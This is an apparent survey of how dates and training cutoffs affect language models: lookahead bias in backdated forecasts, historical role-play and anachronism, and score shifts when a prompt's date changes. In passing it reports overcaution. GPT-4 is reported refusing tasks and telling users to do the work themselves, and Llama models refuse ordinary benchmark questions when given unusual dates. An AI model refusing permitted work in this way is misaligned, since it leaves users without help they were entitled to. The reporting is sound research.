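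A careful design masks only what could give away the answer and measures the effect of each choice. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026) scores analysts' reports on companies after hiding the company's name and ticker, the analyst's target price, and any statement that the target has gone up or down. A language model finds these passages, and the researchers check them against the original and insert placeholders. Other forecasts and explanations remain. For comparison, the researchers also score the reports with no masking, with only the company masked, and with only the target price masked.

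Hiding a company's name but leaving the date is risky, because the model may have learned how the whole market moved that month. Changing the date may not solve this, because the figures may still identify the period. A useful check is to ask the model to name the company and date from the masked text, and if it often can, the masking has failed.

A more direct check is to ask for the outcome without providing any news or data. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a query that gives only a company and a date and asks for the direction of the outcome. A model that learned about the event in training should answer confidently, while one that didn't should decline. In practice a model may guess, so testers should also run the same query on dates after its training cutoff to see how confident its guesses are.

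### Subtracting what the model remembers

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, try to remove remembered outcomes while the model is writing its answer. Their method, FinCAD, runs the model on two prompts at once. One contains the financial data and asks for a decision to buy, sell or hold. The other leaves out the data and encourages the model to recall what happened. For each possible next token, FinCAD combines the two raw scores that the model computes before turning them into probabilities:

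adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Suppose "buy" scores 3 and "sell" scores 2 based on the data, while their scores from memory are 4 and 1. If these are the only options, "buy" has a probability of 73% without a correction. With α = 0.5, the adjusted scores are 1.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 for "buy" and 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 for "sell", so each has a probability of 50%.

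The strength of the correction, α, varies by company and date. FinCAD has the model complete a sentence about whether the stock went up or down after the date, and applies a correction only if the model is more confident than it usually is for that company. This is meant to separate memory of a particular date from a general bias in favor of a company such as NVIDIA.

To test the method, Li and colleagues ranked eleven models by their results from trading an S&P 500 fund in 2010–2020. They compared this ranking with the models' ranking in 2025, which is after all their reported cutoffs. The table shows the average Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

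| Version of the 2010–2020 backtest | Correlation with the 2025 ranking |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.779 |
| Names and tickers masked | 0.547 |
| Stricter instruction against looking ahead | 0.482 |
| FinCAD | 0.846 |

The first row is some evidence for backdating, since the uncorrected ranking was fairly close to the later one. However, much of the agreement comes from four models that did worst in both periods. Among the other seven, the correlation is only about 0.36, calculated from the paper's figures.

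The gain from FinCAD also depends on a single model, Qwen2.5-14B, which ranked among the top three for 2010–2020 but only seventh for 2025. Without it, the same figures give a correlation of 0.94 with no correction and 0.89 with FinCAD. Li and colleagues describe masking names and tickers but not dates, so the low score for masking doesn't rule out the method in general.

FinCAD's developers call it a partial fix. They tested it only on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, with one run per condition. It also needs access to the model's raw output scores, which many commercial services don't provide. FinCAD is promising, but it doesn't yet justify trusting a backdated model's forecasting results.

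Models trained only on text up to a certain date avoid the problem and can help to measure it. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares signals from such models with signals from later versions, whose training text covers the period being forecast. For one model, PIT-4B, the later version's extra information added 40.1 basis points of return, or about 0.4 percentage points.

### When to report a backdated score

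No study has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step addresses a problem found above.

**1. The purpose of the score determines which questions to use.** Only questions resolved after the model's cutoff can support a claim about how accurately a model will forecast future events, how much money a strategy will make, or which of several models forecasts best. The same applies to choosing between prompts for real forecasting, because the prompt that does better on past events may do worse on future ones. A comparison of models needs questions resolved after the latest cutoff among them.

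Questions that opened after a model's release are safer to use, because documented training cutoffs can be wrong. Web search should be off, or limited to pages saved before the forecast date.

**2. Are there enough later questions?** Suppose two models differ by 0.02 in average Brier score, and the per-question difference has a standard deviation of 0.2. It takes about 400 independent questions for the average difference to be twice its standard error. With 100, it would only equal its standard error. If there are too few questions, evaluators can wait for more, or report the result with its uncertainty and add a backdated score under a separate label.

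**3. Run these checks before reporting a backdated score.**

- *Recall:* ask for each outcome without any supporting data. If the model does better than it does on events after its cutoff, it probably remembers some outcomes. Removing the questions it gets right is not enough, because this also removes lucky guesses and leaves weaker memories in place.
- *Cutoff:* compare scores before and after the model's real cutoff with the same prompt and the same forecasting distance. Human forecasts from the time can show whether one group was harder.
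- *Date:* where the question consists mainly of figures, repeat it with a false future date, and then with a second one to measure how much the model reacts to dates in general.
- *Masking:* hide names and dates in questions from both before and after the cutoff. If masking worsens the Brier score by 0.05 before the cutoff and by 0.02 after it, the 0.02 is a rough estimate of the useful information lost, and the other 0.03 may reflect lookahead bias.

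**4. Decide how to report the result.** If the recall or cutoff check finds a clear advantage on past events, the researcher should not report the score as a measure of forecasting ability. If the date check fails, the researcher should also use questions about later events, unless they can show that the model used only background that was public on the forecast date. If the model passes every check, the researcher can report the score as provisional, together with the full prompt, the model's cutoff and release date, and the results of each check. The model's written explanation does not count as a check, even if it shows no knowledge of later events.

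A backdated test is still useful for finding faults that don't depend on accuracy, such as answers in the wrong format or probabilities that don't add up to 100%.

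## Asking a model to speak from a past period

If a model writes a column on electric light in the voice of a London newspaper editor of 1890, researchers have no outcome to score it against, because many different columns would have been believable that year. They can score a forecast dated November 2008 against what happened a year later. Nor does repeating the year 1890 show that the model has adopted the date, since it can do so while still using verb tenses that place the present in the 2020s.

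Historians and social scientists want text written from the perspective of a past period to study questions they can't settle by experiment. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) gives the example of "New Woman" novels, which portrayed independent women around 1900 and may have changed attitudes to marriage. A researcher could fine-tune one model with these novels and another without them, then compare what they write about marriage. Psychologists have proposed comparing how cooperatively simulated Vikings, ancient Romans and early modern Japanese behave in economic games, according to Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*.

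In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth want to reconstruct what people expected before they knew how events would turn out. They argue that no prompt can fully remove a modern language model's hindsight, and compare the model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement who cannot forget that the Second World War followed.

### Three kinds of anachronism

An *anachronism* is anything in a text that doesn't fit the period the text is supposed to come from. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions about the years 1831 to 1930, includes examples of anachronism in style, knowledge and assumptions.

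The example of style comes from a question about what makes blood flow. An 1888 medical textbook calls the heartbeat "the real cause", while a modern model generates "the primary driver". The words "primary" and "driver" both existed in 1888, but the phrase was rare before 1960. The newer phrase also changes the meaning slightly by allowing for other causes.

One knowledge question is about the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, from the standpoint of a 1924 radio handbook. This antenna didn't exist until the 1940s, so the right answer is that there is insufficient information.

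A model's assumptions are harder to check for hindsight than the facts it mentions. When asked to write as a US Army engineer in 1861, GPT-4o predicted that smooth-bore and rifled guns would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". The answer mentions nothing from after 1861, but it presents the success of rifled guns as inevitable, when engineers at the time still had doubts about it.

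### Prompting and fine-tuning in the 2025 study

To test prompting, Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. The system prompt included the book's year. They tried this with one example of period prose and with twenty. For comparison, they trained a small model called GPT-1914 only on books from 1880 to 1914.

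People are poor at dating short passages, so the researchers trained another model to estimate when a text was published. They compared its estimates for the generated passages with those for real ones using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and rises as they overlap less.

| Source of the passages | Divergence from real passages |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one example | 0.310 |
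| GPT-4o, twenty examples | 0.350 |
| GPT-1914 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on about 2,000 period passages | 0.002 |

The estimates for GPT-4o were most often in the twenty-first century, and adding nineteen more examples to the prompt didn't help. This is likely because most of the model's training text was recent, and examples in a prompt don't change its weights. Fine-tuning, which does change the weights, brought a smaller model's style very close to that of the real books.

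The dating model probably relies on broad features of style, so it could miss a modern idea in convincing period prose. The researchers therefore chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was about Alsace, then part of Germany, and another about beri-beri, which many writers then blamed on a fungus instead of a poor diet. They wrote a question for each passage, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the pairs, and tested it only on questions it had not trained on.

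Three experts first judged whether answers were plausible for a writer in 1914. They accepted 48% from the original GPT-4o-mini, 64% from GPT-4o and 80% from the fine-tuned model. They found this difficult and agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.55). They didn't rate any real passages, so it is hard to know how good 80% is. The ratings may also be too high, because the experts didn't penalise disclaimers such as "I am not familiar with x as of 1914", which appeared in up to 20% of some models' outputs.

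A second test was easier to interpret. New experts saw four unlabelled answers to each question and had to pick the one from a period source.

| Source of the answer | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Real period text | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% |

The experts could often recognise the real text, doing better than the 25% expected from guessing. In 45 of their 66 mistakes, they chose the fine-tuned model's answer. Fine-tuning had made the answers much more convincing, but experts could still see differences from the real text. Fine-tuning cost $29.50, compared with an estimated $1,440 to train GPT-1914 on rented computers.

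### Chronologic and the newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models do much better. The evidence comes from Chronologic, which has 866 questions based on 187 texts, including diaries, letters, textbooks, trial records and novels. The researchers avoided famous authors because models are more likely to have memorised their work. To check for memorisation, they asked four models to fill in obscure names missing from 60 passages, and none of the 240 answers was right.

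Each question describes the writer whose perspective the model should take. For example, one asks how central the British official Thomas Babington Macaulay was to Western education in India. The answer should fit a 1922 history by the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu, who credited Indians themselves. A British colonial report of 1882 credited Macaulay, so an answer like the report's would be wrong for Basu, even though both texts are authentic.

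Other questions ask the model to fill in a missing sentence, write a line of dialogue for a character in a novel, or answer from an 1897 encyclopedia. For 520 of the simpler questions, a Claude model compares the model's answer with the period text without being told which is which. The answer passes if Claude rates it at least as good as the period text.

The other 346 questions, including all those that ask for original writing, allow partial credit. Another Claude model compares each answer with several references, some of them authentic and others flawed. A *Bradley–Terry model* then converts the wins and losses into a strength, θ, for each text:

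probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

In the question about rifled guns, the two authentic passages had strengths of 4.33 and 1.40, an average of about 2.87. The researchers convert an answer's distance from this average into a score out of 100, where an answer equal to the average scores 90. GPT-4o's answer had a strength of −1.65 and scored 16.

A separate program scores how well the style matches the target date. A score of 100 means that the estimated dates look like those for real passages. The table gives results for some of the models, including talkie, which was trained on text from before 1931.

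| Model | Filling gaps | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference | Match to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, instruction-tuned | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 60.9 | 98.2 | 76.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 |
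| GPT-5.4, wrong contexts | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 | 91.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 |

Of the tests, writing in context comes closest to asking a model to speak from a past period. The best score rose from 26.0 for GPT-4o to 71.7 for GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra did no better. The researchers treat a difference of 11 points or more as statistically significant, so the differences among the last three OpenAI models and Kimi K3 are not significant.

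To check the scoring, six people compared pairs of answers to 90 questions, including many pairs deliberately chosen to be close. They agreed with the automatic ranking 68.9% of the time and with each other 66.7% of the time. The researchers estimate that each 10 points of lead adds about 5 percentage points to a 50% chance that a reader prefers the higher-scoring model's answer. By that estimate, readers would prefer GPT-5.6 to GPT-4o about 73% of the time.

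Even the best models score well below the 90-point average for authentic passages. Underwood and colleagues found that the models exaggerate whatever sounds most different from the present. For instance, characters in nineteenth-century novels say "thee" and "thou" where they shouldn't, and women are too pious.

The models can often recognise such faults. Shown one of their own low-scoring answers beside the authentic one, reasoning models chose the authentic text 71% to 84% of the time. Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its first draft might therefore help, but this experiment tested only the choice between two finished answers.

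When the researchers paired GPT-5.4's questions with the wrong descriptions of the writer, its writing score fell by about 14 points but its style score hardly changed. Sounding old and sounding like a particular writer are therefore partly separate skills.

Fine-tuning again improved style more reliably than content. After training on 340 examples, GPT-4.1 matched the target dates almost perfectly, but its score for filling gaps fell from 65.6 to 38.9. Its writing score rose by 9.8 points, just short of significance.

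The results exclude Anthropic's models because Claude was the judge. The style scores are also a poor guide to single answers, because early and late errors cancel in the average. GPT-6 Astra's estimated dates, for example, were four years too late on average.

### Models trained only on text up to a date

Training a model from scratch on old text should prevent hindsight, but talkie, which was trained this way, scored only 32.9 for writing in context, less than half of GPT-5.6's score. This is partly because talkie has trouble following complicated instructions.

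Chronologic also includes a test that doesn't require the model to write anything, which compares the probability a model assigns to an authentic answer with the probabilities it assigns to false or anachronistic ones. On the questions about writing in context, the version of talkie without instruction tuning gave the authentic answer the highest probability 24.9% of the time, compared with 8.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B, a much larger modern model. This gives historians more reason to use talkie when measuring how expected a statement would have been in period writing, though Underwood and colleagues don't consider any model good enough for this yet.

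*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents the smaller TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens. Luo and colleagues tested several historical models on 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025. The table counts an event as recalled if the model gives the right year and adds correct information beyond what is in the question. The "looser" column doesn't require the right year.

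| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Events recalled from before the cutoff | Events recalled from after it | After it, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, instruction-tuned | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, best tuned version | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 6.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, fine-tuned | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The models recalled almost nothing from after their cutoffs, but they also recalled little from before them, so their training text could have included later events that they failed to recall here. Direct questions do reveal such leaks. In one published answer, talkie names Franklin Roosevelt as the US president in 1936, and it can also give some details of the Second World War.

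Later text gets into the training data through mistakes in dating. An old book may have a modern introduction, for example. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a series that started before 1913 and continued long afterwards, because their filter had used the series' first year. Modern transcription software also sometimes inserts modern facts when it reads a scanned page. Older software avoids this but makes many errors. In an experiment by Levine and colleagues, its text was only 30% as efficient for training as text transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

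Levine and colleagues trained talkie to hold a conversation by first fine-tuning it on etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar works. They then used Claude to judge its answers and chat with it, which introduced some modern influence. After this training, an earlier version wrote in numbered lists, in the style of web articles. Luo and colleagues were stricter and allowed only answers built from the words of a period passage, plus common words such as "the".

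A training cutoff also doesn't give a model a definite current date. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen reports asking 100 copies of talkie what year it was. The median answer was about 1860, and one response named James Buchanan as president and Abraham Lincoln as his expected successor. A user who wants the model to speak from 1930 therefore still has to specify that year.

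The Ranke-4B models, which Göttlich and colleagues helped to create, have cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, so a researcher could use them to compare periods. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces similar models for Polish text from before 1918, reports that each Ranke-4B model has four billion parameters and was trained on 80 billion tokens.

Finance researchers usually need a separate model for every year, mainly to avoid lookahead bias in forecasts. *DatedGPT* provides twelve, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens, so training all twelve took twelve times as much computing as training one. The instruction examples for each model also come from that year's training documents.

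*ChronoGPT-Instruct*, another such series, starts with a model trained and fine-tuned only on text up to 1999. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that limiting the training text makes these models weaker. It suggests estimating lookahead bias by comparing their results with those of an ordinary model of similar size. The difference will also include any gap in general ability, so it doesn't measure lookahead bias alone.

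*NoLBERT* (2025) uses only training text from 1976 to 1995. Its developers point out that in the early 1900s "running a program" meant organising an event, but by the late twentieth century it meant executing computer code. A model trained on both periods may confuse the two meanings. Narrower training periods might also help historical models with the problem that Breen found, but would leave them with even less text.

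### Steering a model towards a period

*Activation steering* changes a model's activations while it writes, without retraining it. An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel Engine*, tried this on four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest version, they proceed as follows:

1. They have the model do a set of tasks as a person from an older period and again as a modern person.
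2. They average the activations for each role and subtract the modern average from the older one. The result is a vector, *v*, that points towards the older period.
3. While the model answers a new question, they add a little of this vector to its activations, *h*.

new *h* = *h* + λ × |*h*| × *v* / |*v*|

The researchers set λ between 0.05 and 0.15. At 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as the original activation. Other versions also use activations from authentic texts or fit a smooth curve through several periods.

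Steering clearly changes a model's style. When steered towards the English of 1500 to 1700, a model answered a question about living well with "Thou shalt know thyselfe first, then seeke vertue". But even with the version of steering that leaked the least later knowledge for each model, between 19% and 30% of the people, things and ideas in the answers came from after the target period. These results varied widely, and the comparison doesn't include a model that was simply told to write as someone from the period, so it can't show that steering works better than a prompt.

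The method is also too coarse for most modern history. Its latest English period runs from 1700 to the present, so the same category covers an editor in 1890 and a blogger today. The simplest version also takes its vector from a model's own imitation of the past, which may include the exaggerations found in Chronologic.

Style and knowledge are also hard to separate. When An and colleagues removed the main features of style from the vector for the oldest period, the model used more knowledge from after that period. A researcher therefore can't count on a model to write in modern English while keeping to what was known at the time.

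Other researchers have tried steering models towards narrower periods or away from later facts. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) includes a preliminary attempt to steer a small Gemma model to a chosen year between 2015 and 2024, tested only on who was president of France or the United States. *Forecasting With LLMs* (2026) found that strengthening features related to time reduced lookahead bias, but that stronger changes made the models noticeably worse. One feature in a Qwen model improved the score partly by confusing the model about the period. Even when the leakage rate is low, researchers should therefore check that the answers still fit the intended date.

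Steering takes far fewer resources than training a new model. An and colleagues used about 90,000 tokens of authentic text for each period and language. But steering requires access to a model's activations, so it can't be used on the commercial models that did best on Chronologic.

### Using a prompted voice and checking it

A recent model prompted to speak from a past period is good enough for a classroom exercise or a first draft of dialogue, as long as someone who knows the period checks the output. It can also suggest terms and arguments for a historian to look for in the sources. Breen recommends exploring the assumptions and authorities that shaped a past writer's thinking, and warns against treating a chat with a simulated Lincoln as access to Lincoln's private thoughts. Sturgeon and colleagues found that role-play prompts barely changed which claims a model represents as true, which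 is another reason for caution.

A simulated voice isn't evidence of what people believed. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* argues that even models trained on historical text represent the surviving archive, which depends on who could write, what they wrote and what later generations kept. The paper distinguishes claims about texts, about public discussion and about whole populations. That London newspapers praised electric light, for example, is a claim about texts, and showing that Londoners welcomed it would take other evidence. Generating 500 simulated Londoners wouldn't provide that evidence, because all 500 would come from the same model.

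To check a voice such as the London editor of 1890, a user should first collect several columns on electric light that comparable newspapers published within a few years of that date. Less famous columns are better because the model is less likely to have memorised them. The prompt should leave out these columns but describe the editor's paper, readers and politics in detail.

The user can then compare the model's column with the real ones:

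- Was every fact in the column public by 1890? A separate question about a later invention shows whether the model admits that the editor couldn't have known of it.
- Do its distinctive phrases appear in dated books and newspapers of the time? If a phrase becomes common only after 1950, it is probably an anachronism even if each word is old.
- Does it treat something as settled that the real editors still disputed, such as whether electricity would replace gas?
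- Does the column change when the prompt describes a different paper, such as one owned by a gas company? If not, the model may be producing a general Victorian voice.

The last check is to hide one generated column among three real ones and ask someone who knows the period to find it. Someone guessing on twenty such sets would be right about five times, and would be right ten or more times in only about one of every seventy runs of twenty. A reader who does that well can tell the generated columns from the real ones. A lower score doesn't prove that the columns are authentic in every respect, because experts also miss anachronisms. A reasoning model can serve as an extra reader, but the user should check any fault it reports against period sources.

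## How the stated date changes answers that do not depend on it

Changing the date in a prompt should change a newspaper column written as of that date, but not the answer to an algebra problem. However, the date can affect how a language model solves problems unrelated to dates. When a chat template or provider inserts the current date, a test can therefore give different results on different days even though nobody has changed anything.

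### The winter break hypothesis

In late 2023, ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy. It simplified its answers, refused some tasks and told users to do the work themselves. OpenAI replied that it had not intended this and had not updated the model since 11 November, CIO Dive reported. Some users guessed that the model had learned from its training text that people work less in December.

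Rob Lynch tested this guess on GPT-4 Turbo. He gave the model the same coding task with two system prompts, one stating that it was May and the other that it was December, and collected 477 responses to each. Willison (2023) quotes his results, which show an average length of 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December (the post gives no unit), a difference of 5%. According to a t-test, if the stated month had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 2 times in 10 million.

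The difference in average length was clear but small compared with the variation among responses. The p-value implies that individual lengths had a standard deviation of about 630, three times the difference between the months. If the lengths roughly followed a bell curve, a May response would be longer than a December one about 59% of the time.

DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that response lengths are not normally distributed. A t-test is usually still reliable in that case with 477 responses per month. More seriously, SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* reports that he could not reproduce the result, and CIO Dive mentions other users who had trouble repeating it. Matei Zaharia of Databricks and UC Berkeley told CIO Dive that training text from December might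 be less detailed than text from May, but that the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Lynch's experiment also used only one task and one system prompt for each month. Two different dates in May might have produced a difference too, so evidence for a winter effect would need several dates from each month and a range of tasks. In February 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*), but the winter hypothesis remained unproven.

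### Nine models and every date of 2024

In a much broader comparison, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran standard tests on nine open models with every date of 2024, changing only the date on a "Current date:" line in the system prompt. The table shows the difference in score between each model's best and worst date, in percentage points.

| Test | Task | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
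| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 2.30 | 3.51 (gpt-oss-120B) |
| GPQA | Multiple-choice graduate science | 3.80 | 6.06 (gpt-oss-120B) |
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple-choice school science | 1.46 | 2.53 (gpt-oss-120B) |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 7.75 | 14.42 (gpt-oss-120B) |
| HumanEval | Writing Python functions | 4.81 | 7.32 (Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss-20B) |

The date also affected translations from English. The largest gap there was 2.84 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. The researchers had gpt-oss-120B check the questions, and it classified none of them as depending on the date.

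The gaps were larger where the model had to write more. In the multiple-choice tests, the researchers read the answer directly from the probabilities of the next token. In GSM8K, the model writes out a solution, so if the date changes one early word, everything after it can change too. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step on MMLU also made its score vary more with the date. Adding five worked examples to the multiple-choice prompts reduced the average gap only slightly, from 2.52 points to 2.27.

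Even small changes in score can alter a ranking. With the date 26 June 2024 in the prompt, Qwen3-Next 80B ranked first on MMLU and gpt-oss-120B second. With 27 June, they swapped places. Without a date, they scored 82.6% and 83.3% respectively, so a change of less than one percentage point can reverse their order.

No date was consistently better than the others. Across the 27 combinations of a model and a multiple-choice test, the median correlation between accuracy and the time of year was 0.02. Individual correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.53, so some combinations showed a trend, but not in a common direction. A date that was good for one model on one test was no better than average on other tests or for other models. When the researchers compared two sets of scores, both scores for a given date were on the same side of their yearly averages 51% of the time, about as often as expected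 by chance. These results don't support a general winter slump, though these tests measured accuracy and Lynch measured length.

### GPT-5.1 over one week

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested a commercial model, GPT-5.1. OpenAI supplies the date for this model, so they couldn't choose it and instead ran the multiple-choice tests on seven consecutive days, from 3 to 9 December 2025. Scores varied by up to 4% on GPQA, or about eight of its 198 questions. They ran every test twice each day and got identical scores both times, so random variation between runs is an unlikely explanation.

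Still, something besides the date may also have changed from one day to the next. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. Regular daily and weekly patterns accounted for about 20% of the variance in its average scores and produced swings of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. The date changes only once a day, so it can't explain a pattern within the day. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that the provider uses fewer resources to run the model when demand is high. The GPT-5.1 result is therefore consistent with an effect of the date, but it is weaker evidence than the tests on open models, where the researchers controlled everything else.

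### Why the largest gaps overstate a typical difference

Each gap in the table is the difference between the best and worst of 366 dates. Including more dates can widen this gap but not narrow it, even if the typical difference between two dates stays the same. Someone who repeats a test a week later compares only two dates, so they will usually see a smaller difference.

Among 366 values drawn at random from a bell curve, the highest and lowest differ on average by about 5.9 standard deviations and two random values by about 1.1, so the full range is about five times the typical difference. The ratio is somewhat smaller for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, one case where the paper gives enough figures to calculate it. Accuracy was around 67%, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points across dates, so two random dates would typically differ by about 0.6 points, compared with 2.1 points between the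 best and worst dates.

Small tests also have larger gaps, because each answer counts for more. On GPQA, one question is worth half a point. The GSM8K results may come from an even smaller set. Eight of the nine gaps in the paper are multiples of 1/132, after rounding, which suggests the researchers used only about a tenth of the 1,319 questions. A gap of 14 points would then be about 19 questions.

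Random sampling adds further uncertainty to the results for GSM8K, HumanEval and translation. The researchers picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, with a fixed seed, so the same date always gives the same output. But if a new date shifts the probabilities slightly, the same random numbers can pick different words, much as a new seed would. Running a single date with many seeds would show how much of the 14-point gap comes from this, but the paper doesn't report such a test. The multiple-choice results don't have this problem.

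### Flips that cancel out

Zahran and colleagues always took the most probable token instead of sampling at random, and counted changes in individual answers as well as in the total score. They tested the six models whose templates appear in the first section on MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as "use no commas". They used 96 items for each of the 24 model-test combinations.

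Their main measure is *churn*, the share of test items that switch between correct and incorrect when only the date changes. If *a* items go from right to wrong, *b* go from wrong to right, and there are *N* items in total, then

churn = (*a* + *b*) / *N*

change in accuracy = (*b* − *a*) / *N*

Two results from IFEval show how different these can be.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|
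| Dates compared | 14 July 2026 and 17 January 2026 | 17 June 2026 and 2 February 2024 |
| Right with the first date | 68 | 59 |
| Right to wrong | 7 | 22 |
| Wrong to right | 7 | 10 |
| Right with the second date | 68 | 47 |
| Churn | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| Change in accuracy | 0 | −12.5 points |

Llama 3.1 had the same score with both dates, although 14 of its 96 results changed. Comparing only the scores would therefore miss the date's effect.

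The researchers measured the usual amount of churn by comparing nine plausible dates between 2024 and 2026 in all 36 pairs. Across the 24 combinations, the median churn was 6.6% and the highest was 23.7%. The median change in accuracy was only 2.3 points.

This is roughly what one would expect if each flip were equally likely to raise or lower the score. With 96 items, churn of 6.6% is about six flips, which would change the score by about two items on average, or 2 points. On a test with 10,000 items, the same churn would mean 660 flips but would change the score by only about 0.2 points. A larger test makes the total more stable without making the individual results more reliable. Unreliable individual results matter to a researcher who studies which questions a model gets wrong or picks out the hard ones for further training.

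Many of the changed answers come from small reasoning errors. In one item, Llama 3.2 3B had to solve x² + 1 = 0 in a number system where 2 counts as 0. With the date 12 February 2025, it correctly found that x = 1 works. With 10 February, it calculated 1² + 1 = 2, failed to treat this as 0, and answered that there was no solution.

The text of an answer changes even more often than the result. When a model answered the same question under two plausible dates, the two answers differed in 38% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. These differences can affect tests in which one model judges another's answers. Zahran and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare a model's answers to the same IFEval instruction under different dates. They showed it each pair in both orders and counted a verdict only if it was the same both times. When two answers under plausible dates differed, GPT-5.4 rated one of them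 better in 61% to 73% of comparisons.

Some pairs of plausible dates produce much larger differences in answers than the average pair. When the researchers added six dates that changed each model's output unusually strongly, the most different pair had a median churn of 12.0% and a median accuracy gap of 6.2 points. The largest gap was 24.0 points, for gpt-oss-20B on IFEval. Much of this gap came from answers that counted as wrong because the model got stuck in loops and never finished. This happened on 28 of 96 items with the model's usual date and on 42 with 2 February 2024.

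For the two Llama models, the month explained between 41% and 63% of the variation in how much a date changed the output. January dates had the largest effect on Llama 3.2 3B, and December dates also had a large effect. The choice of baseline may explain this without the winter break hypothesis, since the researchers measured the change from a July date and January is the month furthest from July. The December 2023 cutoff printed in the template could also play a part. No plausible date caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy in any of the six models.

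### Dates far outside the present

To find out how much a date could worsen the model's answers, Zahran and colleagues searched about 3.7 million dates from the years 0 to 9999, including impossible ones such as 31 February. They selected the dates that most changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts, then tested them on questions they had not used in the search. The table gives the five losses that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

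| Model and test | Date | Usual accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 17 January 3846 | 70.8% | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 1 May 1342 | 87.5% | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IFEval | 28 September 1963 | 67.7% | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IFEval | 1 July 1963 | 67.7% | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 25 February 1941 | 69.8% | 18.8 |

These losses come largely from refusals. With the 3846 date, 36 of Llama 3.1's MMLU answers went from right to wrong, and an automatic search for typical refusal phrases classified 33 as refusals. For Llama 3.2, the researchers read 41 such answers from MMLU and IFEval and found 25 refusals, 10 ordinary wrong answers, and 6 answers that broke a rule of the task by adding a remark about the date. In one, the remark contained commas, which the instruction had forbidden.

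The models still had most of their knowledge. When the researchers read the probabilities Llama 3.2 assigned to the answer letters instead of having it write an answer, the 1941 date lowered its MMLU score by 5.2 points rather than 18.8.

The December 2023 cutoff in the template has some influence. When the researchers changed the cutoff to 1900 for Llama 3.2, so that the stated date no longer came before it, the loss disappeared on MMLU and fell to 5.2 points on IFEval. But changing the cutoff to 3000 also reduced the losses, even though the stated date still came before it, so the contradiction between the stated date and the cutoff can't be the whole explanation. The exact date also matters, since Llama 3.1 lost 36.5 points when the stated date was 17 January 3846 but gained a point when it was 14 July of the same year.

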